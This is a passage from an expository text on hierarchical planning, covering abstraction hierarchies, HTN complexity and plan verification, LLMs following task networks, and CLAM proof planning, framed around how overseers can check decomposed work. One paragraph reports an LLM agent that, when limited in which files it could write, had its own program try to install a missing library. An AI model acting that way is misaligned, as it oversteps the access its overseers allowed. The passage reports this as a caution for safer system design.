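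*On the Implementation and Evaluation of AbTweak* (Yang, Tenenberg and Woods, 1995) combines these levels of abstraction with partial-order planning. Its planner, AbTweak, protects some of the conditions that the abstract plan has already achieved, so that actions added later can't undo them. This protection doesn't help when no detailed actions exist that could carry out the abstract plan.

### When an abstract plan has no detailed version

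In the storeroom example, suppose someone has locked the west door and left the key inside. The robot can't complete the abstract plan, because it can't reach the key without first opening the door. The only remedy is to go back to the abstract level and choose a different route, perhaps through an east door.

Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, call the desirable case the downward refinement property. A hierarchy of abstraction levels has this property if, whenever the problem has a solution, the planner can turn every abstract plan into a detailed one without revising the abstract plan. Earlier analyses had assumed that hierarchies have this property, but Bacchus and Yang asked what happens if a given abstract plan is refinable, meaning that it has a correct version one level down, only with probability p.

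Their model has L levels and assumes that each gap takes g actions to fill. The planner starts with a single gap between the initial state and the goal. Each of the g actions that fill it leaves a new gap at the next level, and so on, so the final plan contains gᴸ actions. With b choices per step, filling one gap requires a search of about bᵍ sequences. If every abstract plan is refinable, the total is

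bᵍ × (1 + g + g² + … + gᴸ⁻¹).

With ten choices per step, two actions per gap and five levels, the final plan has 32 actions. The planner searches 3,100 sequences, compared with 10³² if it searched for the whole plan directly.

If p is less than 1, the planner also spends time on abstract plans that can't be refined into a solution. Let B be the number of possible refinements of each abstract plan. On average, pB of these are refinable. Bacchus and Yang found that if pB is below 1, the total work grows at the same rate as in the ideal case, because the planner soon runs out of ways to refine a bad plan. If pB is exactly 1, the total grows faster by a factor of L. If pB is above 1 but p is still below 1, it grows faster by a factor of about (pB)ᴸ, because the planner refines many bad plans almost to completion.

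So the search takes the most work at intermediate values of p. In the same example with B = 10, the formulas give about 18,000 sequences if 1% of abstract plans are refinable, 280,000 if half are, and 160,000 if 90% are. Even the last figure is about 50 times the number when every plan is refinable. Bacchus and Yang had already reported such a boundary region in *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* (1992), where they compared it to other search problems that are hardest when solutions are neither very common nor very rare. The region of low p where the search takes little work is of little practical use, because most abstract plans have many possible refinements, so p would have to be tiny for pB to stay below 1.

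The formulas probably exaggerate the cost at intermediate values of p, though. They assume that a dead end begins with a refinable plan with probability p. But the model also treats failures as independent, so if p is 50% and a refinable plan has ten refinements, the chance that none of them can be refined further is only 1 in 1,024. Nearly all dead ends would then be plans that the planner can't refine even once, and it would drop them immediately. This correction reduces the cost at p = 50% from 280,000 sequences to about 6,000.

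However, failures in real problems often have a common cause. If the key is inside the storeroom, every version of the plan that uses the west door will fail, however the robot approaches the door and wherever it stops first. A planner that settles those other details before considering the lock may try every version. Common causes would therefore produce the long, wasted searches that the formulas describe, even though independent failures wouldn't. They would also explain why, in the experiments that led Bacchus and Yang to build their model, abstraction made ABSTRIPS and AbTweak more efficient only when most abstract plans were refinable, and sometimes slowed planning when they weren't.

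Bacchus and Yang found that, for a given set of refinement probabilities, a hierarchy usually does better if the low ones come first, so that plans become more likely to succeed as they get more detailed. A planner should therefore deal early with the details most likely to ruin a plan, before it has done much work on that plan. Bacchus and Yang's program HIGHPOINT used test problems to improve hierarchies produced by ALPINE, Knoblock's automatic system, and the improved hierarchies made planning more efficient. They also gave a test that can sometimes guarantee, from the form of the actions alone, that a hierarchy has the downward refinement property. A hierarchy that fails the test may still have the property.

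All these figures also assume that the gaps don't interact. Solving r gaps together means searching about bʳᵍ sequences, which is 10¹⁰ for five interacting gaps in the example. That is far more than the search caused by unrefinable plans at any value of p, so dependencies between the parts can increase the search more than a fairly high rate of failed plans does.

### Plans that are correct but far too long

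A planner that completes its abstract plan may still produce a much longer plan than necessary. Knoblock showed that automatically generated abstractions could make planning exponentially faster in some cases. But Bäckström and Jonsson proved in 1995 that the same method can produce plans exponentially longer than the shortest one, a result they recall in *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning*. Such a plan takes exponential time just to write down, so planning is slow on these problems even if every refinement works on the first attempt.

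A plan can become absurdly long even if each addition is reasonable given the level above it. If filling in the details doubles the plan's length at each level, ten levels turn one abstract step into 1,024 actions. A direct solution might need only ten, but a planner that fills one gap at a time never compares the two plans.

Bäckström and Jonsson conclude that few, if any, abstraction methods guarantee a saving, and that knowing whether one will help requires careful analysis of the particular domain. Even two versions of ABSTRIPS with nearly identical definitions had fundamentally different computational properties.

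This is a problem for anyone who hopes to approve a plan in outline and leave the details to others. A reviewer who saw only the robot's abstract plan would have no reason to reject it, because there is a west door, it leads to the storeroom, and the robot can push the box. Reading the plan more carefully would not reveal that the key is on the wrong side of the door.

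## Hierarchical task networks and the cost of interleaving subtasks

The planners described so far work out their own subgoals. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planners instead split tasks into subtasks using methods that a person has written in advance. HTNs have exact definitions, so researchers have proved how hard it is to find a plan by splitting tasks and how hard it is to check one.

### Compound tasks and task methods

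An HTN planner starts with tasks to carry out, whereas STRIPS starts with facts to make true. A primitive task is a single action with preconditions and effects. A compound task is anything larger, and a task method is a rule that replaces a compound task with smaller ones. The method may also require some of the smaller tasks to come before others. The planner keeps applying methods until only actions remain, then looks for an order that respects these constraints and satisfies every action's preconditions.

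Suppose a van at a depot has to deliver parcels A and B to Elm Street. The top task, "deliver both parcels", has one method, which replaces it with "deliver A" and "deliver B" in either order. The method for delivering a parcel has four steps in a fixed order: get the van to the depot, load the parcel, get the van to Elm Street, unload the parcel. "Get the van to a place" has two methods: drive there, or do nothing, which is allowed only if the van is already there.

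After the planner applies the first two kinds of method, it has eight tasks in two chains of four. If it finishes the chain for A before starting the one for B, the plan has seven actions: load A, drive to Elm Street, unload A, drive back, load B, drive to Elm Street, unload B. If it switches between the chains, the plan needs only five: load A, load B, drive to Elm Street, unload A, unload B. Switching saves two drives because the van is already in the right place whenever the second chain needs it. Planning researchers call this interleaving. It is sometimes necessary, because a van with fuel for only one drive can't follow the longer plan.

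Tasks can express things that goals can't. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) points out that buying a house achieves the goal of having one but doesn't carry out the task of building one. A round trip to New York is hard to express as a goal, because the traveller ends up where they started. An HTN planner also accepts only plans that its methods can produce. If someone without a driving licence needs to get to New York, a STRIPS-style planner might send them to driving school first. An HTN can rule this out with a method for driving that applies only to people who already have a licence. So whoever writes the methods controls how the planner gets a result, which an overseer might want.

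The first planners of this kind were Sacerdoti's NOAH, described in 1975, a year after ABSTRIPS, and Austin Tate's NONLIN, from 1977. Tate hoped NONLIN would bring planning closer to the methods engineers used to schedule projects. DEVISER and SIPE followed in the 1980s. By 1994 most practical planning systems used HTNs, but there was little theory about them, and some researchers regarded the hierarchy as only a way to speed up the search. Nau and colleagues later built SHOP and its successor SHOP2, which plan tasks in the order of execution, so the current state of the world is available at every planning step. The International Planning Competition, where researchers compare their programs on common problems, added its first hierarchical planning track in 2020 (Behnke, Höller and Bercher, 2021, *Proceedings of 10th International Planning Competition*).

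### Why interleaving can make planning undecidable

Erol and colleagues proved that if subtasks may interleave, the question of whether a plan exists is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every HTN problem. A program that tries longer and longer decompositions will eventually find a plan if there is one, but may run forever if there isn't.

This is surprising because the world in these problems has only finitely many states. If a STRIPS plan visits the same state twice, the planner can cut out the actions in between, so it has to consider only a finite number of plans. An HTN planner can't do this, because those actions may be part of a task it has to carry out, as in the round trip to New York.

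The proof uses context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for producing strings of letters, called words. In one grammar, the symbol S can become "ab", or it can become "a", another S and then "b". This grammar produces ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. In a second grammar, the symbol T can become "aab", or it can become another T followed by "b". This grammar produces aab, aabb, aabbb and so on. The only word that both grammars produce is aabb.

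Task methods can imitate these rules, with compound tasks as the symbols and actions as the letters. Suppose two tasks, S and T, share a slate with room for one letter. S consists of actions that write letters, each of which requires a blank slate. T consists of actions that wipe letters, and "wipe a" works only if the slate shows an "a". The slate starts blank and has to end blank. Any plan must therefore alternate between writing a letter and wiping the same letter, so S and T have to spell the same word. Here that word is "aabb", so the plan is to write and wipe "a" twice, then write and wipe "b" twice.

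A plan exists exactly when the two grammars have a word in common. Whether they do is easy to see in this example, but mathematicians have proved that no program can decide it for every pair of grammars. No program can decide plan existence for every HTN problem either, because such a program could also solve the grammar problem. This version of the proof, with a single slot for the shared letter, follows *Symmetries and Other Variations of “End-Recursive” HTN Problems* (Tang and Bercher, 2026). The original proof by Erol and colleagues works in much the same way.

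This result matters for factored cognition because each task is easy by itself. A program can quickly find a word that either grammar produces. The two tasks share at most one letter at a time, but the number of letters that pass between them has no limit, and a choice early in one word can restrict the other task much later. So the size of each message is a poor guide to how independent two parts are if they can exchange any number of messages.

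The boundary between solvable and unsolvable problems is also hard to predict. Tang and Bercher started with a restricted kind of HTN in which every method contains at most one compound task, which must come last. They then let the planner start with several compound tasks at once, in any order, and let some methods put their compound task first. Neither change alone makes planning harder in the worst case, but both together make it undecidable, even with just two tasks at the start.

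### Fixed orders and limits on recursion

If the initial tasks and the steps within each method have a completely fixed order, a planner has to finish each task before it starts the next. It can then summarise each task in a table that records, for every pair of states, whether the task can take the world from the first to the second. It fills in the entries for actions first, then those for methods whose steps it has already filled in, and repeats this until nothing changes. With ten facts there are 1,024 states, so the table has about a million entries per task. The table is always finite, though it can be enormous for larger problems.

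These summaries are possible because the tasks are independent. Someone can work out what "deliver A" does from each starting state without knowing how anyone delivers B. If the tasks interleave, the summary is no longer enough, because another task may move the van halfway through "deliver A".

The other remedy is to forbid recursion, so that no task can lead back to itself. This works even with interleaving, because every task then expands to a limited depth. Erol and colleagues give the example of manufacturing, where a factory makes components and then assembles them. Plans can still be extremely long. If each task consists of two copies of the task one level down, a hierarchy of 30 compound tasks produces more than a billion actions.

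Alford, Bercher and Aha (2015), in *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning*, worked out exactly how hard the problem is under these restrictions. Their results for problems without variables, together with the original undecidability result, are as follows.

| Where a task may lead back to itself | Fixed order | Interleaving allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | PSPACE | NEXPTIME |
| Only in the last step of a method | PSPACE | EXPSPACE |
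| Anywhere | EXPTIME | Undecidable |

The names describe the resources a program needs in the worst case. PSPACE requires memory that grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. STRIPS planning without variables is also in this class. EXPTIME requires exponential time, NEXPTIME requires exponential time even if the program can guess the right choices, and EXPSPACE requires exponential memory. In every row, interleaving moves the problem to a higher class. Recursion in the last step adds less difficulty than recursion elsewhere because all the other steps are finished before the task starts again, so unfinished work doesn't accumulate. Methods with variables, such as one rule for delivering any parcel, usually make the worst case exponentially harder again.

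These are worst cases, and many practical problems are much easier. A fixed order can also force a longer plan or rule out the only one that works, as in the delivery example and the Sussman anomaly.

A third way to make planning decidable is to let the planner insert actions that no method calls for. The extra freedom helps because the planner can cut out repeated tasks and put back any actions it still needs. But an overseer who wrote the methods to exclude certain behaviour would lose much of that control.

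### Checking a finished plan

In STRIPS-style planning, checking a plan is much easier than finding one. The checker goes through the actions in order, confirms that each one's preconditions hold, updates the state and tests whether the goal holds at the end. An HTN plan must also be one that the methods could have produced.

This second test makes checking hard. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015), in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, proved that verifying a plan is NP-complete, so a checker can quickly confirm an explanation of how the methods produced the plan, but nobody knows how to find one quickly in every case. The result holds even if the actions have no preconditions or effects and the methods have no recursion or ordering constraints.

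Their proof turns a known hard problem about networks into a question about a plan. Suppose six roads connect five towns, and someone wants to choose three towns so that every road has a chosen town at one end. The plan to be checked consists of 30 visits, six to each town. The methods allow three kinds of task:

- six road tasks, each of which becomes one visit to a town at either end of that road
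- two large tasks, each of which becomes six visits to a single town
- twelve filler tasks, each of which becomes one visit to any town

The two large tasks use up all the visits to two of the towns, so the road tasks must use visits to the other three. This works only if every road touches at least one of those three towns. Even when given all 30 visits, the checker must solve the network problem to decide which visit belongs to which task.

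Checking becomes easy again if the order is fixed, at least for methods without variables. The checker can then treat the plan as a sentence and the methods as a grammar, and the time it needs grows with the cube of the plan's length. Checking is also easy if the planner supplies the decomposition tree, which records the method it used for each task and the action in the plan that each leaf stands for. Behnke and colleagues showed that a list of the methods used isn't enough without these links to actions, because a plan may contain many actions with the same name, and matching them to the leaves is NP-complete.

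An overseer should therefore ask for the tree as well as the answer. A planner that found its plan by decomposition has already built the tree, while a checker without it may have to redo much of that work. The tree also suits factored checking, because one person can confirm that a single task was split according to an approved method without looking at the others. Somebody still has to go through the whole sequence of actions to check that each one can be performed.

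The organisers of the 2020 competition adopted this rule and required the programs to return their decompositions. *Compiling HTN Plan Verification Problems into HTN Planning Problems*, by Höller, Wichlacz and colleagues, explains that this isn't always convenient. Many planners rewrite the problem before solving it and must then translate the tree back, and a program that shortens a finished plan may no longer have a tree that fits. But the check is useful. Höller and colleagues collected 1,544 invalid plans from early versions of the competing programs.

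They also tested what a checker can do without a tree. Their approach fixes the position of every action in the plan, forbids all other actions and uses an ordinary HTN planner to determine whether the HTN methods can produce that exact sequence. If they can, the planner's solution supplies the missing tree. With a limit of ten minutes per plan, one version settled 99% of the valid plans and 97% of the invalid ones in the fixed-order problems. In the problems that allowed interleaving, the version that did best on valid plans settled 99% of them but only 46% of the invalid ones, while another settled 90% of the valid plans and 93% of the invalid ones. Lin, Behnke and Bercher have since developed a faster checker for plans from problems that allow interleaving. Checking without a tree can therefore work in practice despite the worst case, but having the tree is still much better.

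Sometimes even the tree is too large. Lauer, Lin and Bercher (2025) found in *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* that when methods contain variables, as they usually do, checking a plan is PSPACE-complete or harder, even with a fixed order. One reason is that a compound task can turn into other compound tasks an enormous number of times before it produces a single action, so a plan of a few actions may have a tree that nobody could read. An overseer can reduce this risk by requiring methods that keep trees short.

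Judging an unfinished plan is harder still. Behnke and colleagues showed that it is undecidable in general whether a sequence of actions could begin an allowed plan. So a monitor that has only the actions taken so far can't always determine whether a system is still following its methods.

The same issue arises when a plan needs repair. Suppose the van breaks down after collecting both parcels. The driver could carry them to Elm Street on foot, but no method permits this, so a repair program that considered only the delivery would produce an invalid plan. Researchers have repaired plans using an encoding closely related to Höller and colleagues'. It makes the new plan begin with the actions already performed, and the planner must then find an ending that the methods allow.

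All these checks take the methods for granted, so a plan can pass even if an approved procedure leaves out an important step.

### Who writes the task methods

People usually write methods by hand, which is slow, expensive and error-prone. In *Learning Hierarchical Task Knowledge for Planning* (2025), Langley says that programs that learn methods from examples have existed for about two decades but haven't replaced manual construction. He divides the learning problem into three parts, which the parcel example can illustrate. A learner might receive only the finished sequence: load A, load B, drive to Elm Street, unload A, unload B.

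The program first has to find the hierarchy by grouping loading A and unloading A into one task, even though other actions come between them. Then it has to treat delivering A and delivering B as the same kind of task, so that one method can cover both. Finally, it has to learn when each method applies. For example, the van can skip a drive only if it is already in the right place. Langley considers this last part the hardest and calls it the "weakest link" of current programs. Some programs infer conditions by analysing a single example, but these conditions are often too narrow. Others compare many successes and failures, so they need far more examples than a person would.

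Learned methods can miss dependencies. For instance, a program may learn that building a tower involves putting A on B and B on C without learning which to do first. As with ABSTRIPS, bad splits can make planning slower than not splitting. Langley adds that planners without such knowledge have improved so much that many researchers see little need to learn it.

### Language models that follow a task network

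Language models offer another way to use HTNs, because they can carry out steps written in ordinary English. *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (Hsiao, Roberts and Smith, 2026) describes a system built at the US Naval Research Laboratory that gives a model one subtask at a time. The model can read and write files. When it reports that it has finished, a separate language model call checks whether the subtask is complete, and the system moves to the next subtask only if it is. The paper compares hand-written methods, methods written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no methods, with a limit of 100 steps per problem.

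In the travel test, each model had to book an outward flight, a return flight and a hotel for each of 43 requests. Without methods, the open-weight model GPT-oss-120b never booked even the first flight correctly. With hand-written methods, it booked the first flight correctly in 81% of cases, both flights in 60% and the whole trip in 40%. The smaller Nemotron 70b completed 12% of the trips with methods and none without them.

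Hand-written methods helped in the other tests too. On 20 problems about finding a dish to make from given ingredients, they raised GPT-oss-120b's success rate from 0% to 25% and that of a version of Nemotron tuned for coding from 50% to 80%. As blocks-world problems grew from three blocks to nine, GPT-oss-120b still solved about 70% with methods, but under 5% without. The much smaller GPT-oss-20b did better with methods than GPT-oss-120b did without them.

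Gemini wrote methods for the blocks world and for a game about moving units around a map, after seeing a description of the problem and two examples. These methods generally worked better than none, but had mixed results compared with the hand-written ones. Hsiao and colleagues found that Gemini's methods tended to be less specific. This fits Langley's view that the broad outline of a task is easier to get than the details of when and how to do each part.

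The large gains partly reflect a weak baseline. Without methods, GPT-oss-120b often kept rereading the same two files until it ran out of steps, and the researchers note that telling it to take notes could fix this in some tests. All the models that executed the tasks were also far weaker than the best ones available by late 2026, which may need less guidance. The study is therefore better evidence that splitting a task well helps a weak leaf solver than that strong models need the task split for them.

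The system avoids interleaving by putting all subtasks in a fixed order. Hsiao and colleagues' explanation of why splitting should help also assumes that success on a subtask depends only on its preconditions, not on how the model did the earlier ones. They acknowledge that whether this holds depends on how strict the preconditions and checks are. In the travel test, the model chooses flights before it looks at hotels. If the flights use up too much of the budget, as in the earlier example of the two clerks, the published procedure has no step for going back to choose cheaper ones.

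The methods also do not limit how a model carries out a step. In one run, the model wrote a program that needed a missing software library, and tried to make the program install it instead of using another library. Hsiao and colleagues had restricted which files the model could read and write directly, but not what its programs could do. They warn that neither instructions nor a task network is enough to prevent such behaviour, and recommend running these systems in a closed environment.

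## Proof planning in the CLAM system

People have to write the methods for an HTN planner by hand, but mathematicians already have informal methods for proofs. For example, a statement about every whole number often calls for induction, and most proofs by induction go through the same few stages. In *The Use of Explicit Plans to Guide Inductive Proofs* (1988), Alan Bundy proposed describing such techniques in a form that a planning program could combine. The program would plan the whole proof, and a theorem prover would then carry out the plan with little or no search.

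A plan of this kind would be close to what factored cognition needs, because it would split a proof into parts before anyone had worked on them and briefly describe what each part had to achieve. Bundy's group at the University of Edinburgh built a planner called CLAM to test the idea. CLAM proved many theorems, but it did not plan their proofs in advance.

### Tactics and proof methods

A theorem prover can work backwards from a theorem by applying any rule of logic or algebra that fits, then doing the same to the result. Several rules usually fit at each step, so there are soon too many possibilities to manage. Programmers had already reduced some of this work with tactics, programs that each apply a series of rules. One tactic might simplify an equation, while another might carry out an entire proof of a familiar kind.

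Bundy gave each tactic a description called a proof method. Like an action in STRIPS, a method has preconditions and effects, but these describe the form of a formula instead of the positions of blocks. For example, a precondition may require a formula to contain a certain function, and an effect may be that the formula no longer contains it. A planner can chain methods by matching the effects of one with the preconditions of the next.

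The first methods came from a theorem prover by Boyer and Moore, which was very good at induction for reasons that its published description didn't always make clear. Bundy wanted to explain this success, and he did so in a simple case by proving that if a theorem meets the preconditions of his plan for induction and every tactic in the plan succeeds, the plan has its stated effects.

A tactic may fail even when its preconditions hold. Suppose a tactic must remove the "+ 1" from the statement "(x + 1) × y is even". It can multiply out the brackets, which gives x × y + y, and then use the rule that a sum is even if both its terms are. The statement "x + 1 is even" meets the same preconditions, but the program has no rule for it, because its definition of "even" relates x + 2 to x. Stricter preconditions could exclude this case. But Bundy pointed out that checking a precondition strict enough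 to guarantee success would amount to running the tactic "unofficially" beforehand.

### The standard plan for induction

A proof by induction that something is true of every whole number has two parts. The base case shows that it holds for 0, and the step case shows that if it holds for a number, it also holds for the next one. The assumption in the step case is called the induction hypothesis. Induction on lists works the same way, with the empty list as the base case and one more item at the front in the step case.

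Induction splits a theorem unusually well, because the two cases together prove it and someone can prove either without knowing how the other is proved. But induction can take infinitely many forms. It can go up in twos or follow the branches of a tree, and a theorem that is easy to prove with one form may be hopeless with another. Bundy's *Proof Planning* (1996) counts choosing the form of induction among the hardest search problems in automating inductive proof.

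Boyer and Moore's program chose a form of induction based on the functions in the theorem. If a function processes a list one item at a time, induction should probably add one item at a time too. CLAM also looked ahead in the proof. According to Bundy, its method for induction requires that the next stage of the proof be possible in the step case, and the planner searches for a form of induction that permits it. CLAM therefore had to try some of the work within a part of the proof before it could choose how to split the proof.

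After the split, the base case often follows from definitions alone. In the step case, the planner rewrites the goal until the induction hypothesis appears inside it, and then uses the hypothesis to finish the proof. Bundy's group called the rewriting stage rippling.

### Rippling

A standard example concerns two ways of reversing a list. In the notation below, nil is the empty list, h::t is the list whose first item is h and whose remaining items form the list t, and ++ joins two lists. The function rev reverses the rest of the list and attaches the first item at the end:

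rev(nil) = nil

rev(h::t) = rev(t) ++ (h::nil)

The function qrev is faster. It moves items one at a time from the front of the first list to the front of a second:

qrev(nil, l) = l

qrev(h::t, l) = qrev(t, h::l)

If the first list is [a, b, c] and the second starts empty, the second becomes [a], then [b, a], then [c, b, a].

The theorem is that rev(k) ++ l = qrev(k, l) for all lists k and l. In the base case, k is empty, and by the definitions both sides equal l. In the step case, the hypothesis is that rev(t) ++ L = qrev(t, L) for every list L, and the goal is rev(h::t) ++ l = qrev(h::t, l).

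Apart from the letter l, the goal differs from the hypothesis only in the "h::" in front of each t. Rippling marks these differences, called wave-fronts, and allows only rewriting steps that move them and leave everything else intact. A wave-front may move either outwards, until it surrounds a complete copy of the hypothesis, or into a sink, which is a position where the hypothesis allows any value. Here the sink is the position of l, because the hypothesis holds for every L.

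| Step | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the goal | rev(h::t) ++ l | qrev(h::t, l) |
| Apply the definitions of rev and qrev | (rev(t) ++ (h::nil)) ++ l | qrev(t, h::l) |
| Regroup the joined lists | rev(t) ++ ((h::nil) ++ l) | qrev(t, h::l) |
| Simplify the left side | rev(t) ++ (h::l) | qrev(t, h::l) |

The last line is the hypothesis with h::l in place of L, so the proof is complete. On the right, h moved directly into the sink, while on the left it first moved out of rev, and regrouping then put it next to l. If the theorem had covered only the case where l is empty, the same plan would have failed because there would have been no sink.

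The regrouping rule works in both directions, so a prover without guidance could regroup three lists, undo the change and repeat this forever. The marks prevent this because rippling uses a rule only if it moves a marked difference in a permitted direction. Bundy, Stevens and colleagues proved in *Rippling* (1993) that rippling always terminates.

### What CLAM proved

By 1996 CLAM could prove most of the standard inductive theorems its developers tried, using only about a dozen tactics. Bundy reported that the planner typically searched a space many orders of magnitude smaller than the space of individual proof steps and rarely had to revise a choice. The planner found plans for a "high percentage" of the test theorems, although he gave no exact figure. CLAM's most impressive result was a proof that the design of a complete microprocessor, the Gordon Computer, met its specification.

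Researchers also used proof planning to turn simple programs into more efficient ones, to construct programs from specifications, and to prove theorems by diagonalisation, the technique behind Cantor's proof that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Outside mathematics, they applied it to bridge, Go and configuring systems from parts. This is a wide range for one way of splitting problems. Rippling was also useful beyond induction, for instance in summing series.

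### Why CLAM could not plan ahead

In *A Critique of Proof Planning* (2002), Bundy compared these achievements with his original hopes. Forming a whole plan before starting the proof had turned out to be impossible in practice, because the planner often couldn't check a method's preconditions against an abstract description of a formula.

Rippling, for example, requires a marked difference in the goal, a rule that fits part of the goal, and a sink for any difference moving inwards. In the proof about rev and qrev, the regrouping step applies because the definition of rev has just produced three lists joined in a certain way. Knowing only that the previous step had moved a difference outwards wouldn't be enough to tell whether any rule would fit next. The simplest way to find out was to run the earlier tactics and look at the result, so CLAM alternated between planning a step and carrying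 it out, working from one end of the proof to the other.

Unlike the robot with the locked door, which had an abstract plan but no possible detailed version of it, CLAM often couldn't form even an abstract plan without doing the detailed work.

Horn's Oyster2 system kept the preconditions from proof planning but applied each tactic as soon as its preconditions held, without building a plan. Its results were comparable to those of early versions of CLAM. So, at least in those versions, CLAM's advantage over ordinary provers probably came mostly from the preconditions, which showed when each technique was worth trying.

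This is discouraging for anyone who wants to approve an outline before the work begins, but it applies to some kinds of split more than others. Each of CLAM's methods turned one goal into another, and the exact form of the new goal depended on how the transformation went. But a mathematician can state a lemma exactly before anyone has proved it, although finding a suitable one is hard.

Planning would remain difficult even if every precondition were easy to check. Walsh's *Some Complexity and Correctness Results for Proof Planning* (2000) proved that no program can always determine whether a valid plan exists. The proof uses methods to imitate a computer. The goal describes the computer's current state, each method replaces that state with the next one, and the last method applies only when the computer has stopped and accepted its input. A plan then exists exactly when the computer eventually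 stops and accepts its input, which no program can decide in general.

Walsh's example is a single chain of steps, each of which takes one formula and passes on another, so it has none of the interleaving found in the undecidable HTN problems. A fixed order made HTN planning decidable, but it isn't enough here, because formulas can grow without limit and no finite table can cover them all.

Checking a finished plan is easier, since a program can test each method in turn, provided it can decide every precondition. But the plan may be very long. In Walsh's encoding of the Towers of Hanoi as a proof-planning problem, 20 disks require a plan of 1,048,575 steps. A valid plan also doesn't guarantee that the theorem is true, because the tactics may still fail to produce a formal proof.

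### Proofs outside the plan space

CLAM searched so little because it considered only proofs that its methods could produce. The same restriction prevented it from finding some proofs. A difficult theorem may need a technique that nobody has described as a method, or a familiar technique in circumstances that the method's preconditions exclude. Bundy gives the example of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, whose proofs introduced a new kind of argument. CLAM would never find such a proof, though an exhaustive search through individual steps could in principle, probably only after an absurdly long time.

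Some preconditions are necessary for a tactic to work, while others only predict whether it will be useful. Bundy's first remedy was to use as few predictive preconditions as possible, although removing all of them could make the search too large again. Critics, which propose repairs when a method fails, also extend the range of proofs, but like the methods, they are a fixed collection.

A more radical remedy is to allow any legal proof step once the planner has tried everything else. This could restore completeness if the rest of the search always ended. Bundy didn't expect it to lead to new kinds of proof very often, "if at all". He speculated that a program might learn a new method from a lucky success, but it would also have to invent the concepts needed to describe the method, such as the wave-front in the case of rippling.

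People who used the planner interactively faced the same restriction. XBarnacle, an interface to CLAM, explained why a method did or didn't apply and let users override its preconditions. This helped them direct a proof, but they could still choose only among the system's methods. Bundy suggested letting users make individual proof steps themselves, but these steps came without a description of what they required or achieved, so nobody could say how they fitted into the plan.

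An overseer who approves a fixed set of ways to split problems faces a similar choice. A small set is easier to inspect and keeps workers from straying from the problem, but it excludes solutions that nobody anticipated. If workers may also take any legal step, the overseer no longer has a description of what each step is for.

Good methods were also hard to write. A developer might work from a few examples and produce a method that handled little else. Adding a special rule for each failure would make the planner harder to explain, and critics might suspect that its developers had tuned it to a handful of impressive theorems. A precondition could also be too loose because a developer had assumed something that didn't hold elsewhere. Bundy recommended testing methods on large, varied sets of theorems from independent sources and recording how often each method was used. Without such tests,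 CLAM's high success rate shows that its methods suited standard inductive theorems, but not how well they would work on unfamiliar ones.

### Shared unknowns

CLAM seemed to have avoided at least one problem of earlier planners. Bundy wrote in 1996 that goal interaction, which causes the Sussman anomaly, hadn't been an issue in proof planning, and that it wasn't obvious what such interaction would even be in mathematics. Melis (1996), in *Island Planning and Refinement*, explained that applying rules of logic, unlike stacking blocks, doesn't destroy the conditions that other steps rely on, so proving one lemma never makes another false.

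The subgoals of a proof may not be independent. Suppose the theorem is that there is an integer x with x² = 9 and x < 0. The obvious split is to have one person show that x² = 9 and another show that x < 0. The first chooses 3 and the second chooses −1. Both have completed their parts, but neither number proves the theorem. Only −3 meets both conditions, and the first person had no reason to prefer it to 3.

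The same can happen with any theorem of the form "there is an x with P(x) and Q(x)". The two subgoals share the unknown x, so a value that satisfies one may not satisfy the other, even though solving one doesn't undo the work on the other. The clerks who had to agree on a date had the same problem. Provers that search AND-OR graphs need an extra mechanism to handle such shared choices. For example, Konev and Jebelean's *Solution Lifting Method for Handling Meta-Variables in TH∃OREM∀* describes a technique for finding values that fit across the whole tree.

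Bundy's remark applies better to theorems like the one about rev and qrev. That theorem holds for all lists, so proving it doesn't require choosing one. The hypothesis does leave L open, but L occurs only in the step case, so the base case doesn't constrain it. But in the same list of features in which she denied goal interaction, Melis noted that a proof planner often has infinitely many possible values to consider for its unknowns, and so needs a careful way to control them.

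### Postponing the choice

One solution is for the planner to replace x with a meta-variable, a placeholder for an expression to be chosen later, and let each subgoal narrow the possibilities. In the example, the first subgoal leaves 3 and −3, and the second excludes 3. Bundy calls this middle-out reasoning, because a planner can work on the middle of a proof before it has settled the beginning. A single line of search with a placeholder represents all the lines that would follow from particular choices. Matching takes more computation with a placeholder, but much less than exploring every choice separately. Bundy considered this one of the main benefits of proof planning, and the part of the original idea of advance planning that had survived.

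Omega, a proof planner developed at Saarland University in Germany, applied the approach to theorems about limits. A function f has the limit A at a point a if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that f(x) is within ε of A whenever x is within δ of a but not equal to a.

Suppose f has the limit A and g has the limit B, and the prover has to show that f + g has the limit A + B. Given ε, it must find a single δ. The error in the sum is at most the error in f plus the error in g, so it is enough to keep each below ε/2. Because f and g have limits, there is a distance δ₁ that does this for f and a distance δ₂ that does it for g. The remaining subgoals are δ > 0, δ ≤ δ₁ and δ ≤ δ₂. If δ₁ is 0.1 and δ₂ is 0.05, someone who worked only on f might choose δ = 0.1, and the proof for g would fail.

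Omega puts a placeholder D in place of δ. When it reaches a subgoal such as D ≤ δ₁, it passes the inequality to a separate program called a constraint solver. If the new inequality is consistent with those already collected, Omega treats the subgoal as finished. If not, the solver rejects it and the planner has to try something else. At the end, the solver works out that D can be the smaller of δ₁ and δ₂. *Proof Planning Limit Problems with Multiple Strategies* (Meier and Melis, 2004) notes that this is the standard choice in textbooks.

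The tolerance is also a shared budget, like the traveller's £600, but it is much easier to divide. Giving half to each function always works, because both can meet any tolerance, however small, if x is close enough to a, so the split requires no other knowledge of f or g.

*Extensions of Constraint Solving for Proof Planning* (Melis, Zimmer and Müller, 2000) describes several features that the solver needs but standard solvers lacked. If the planner abandons part of a proof, the solver must withdraw the constraints that came from it. The solver must also respect the order in which variables are chosen. A single δ has to work for every x, so its value may depend on ε but not on x. A solver that ignored this could produce an invalid proof.

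Some constraints apply only in certain cases. Omega proved, for example, that a function with a derivative at a is continuous there. The definition of the derivative involves dividing by x − a, so the proof has to treat x = a separately. The solver records which case each constraint belongs to, then looks for a value of D that satisfies the constraints from both cases.

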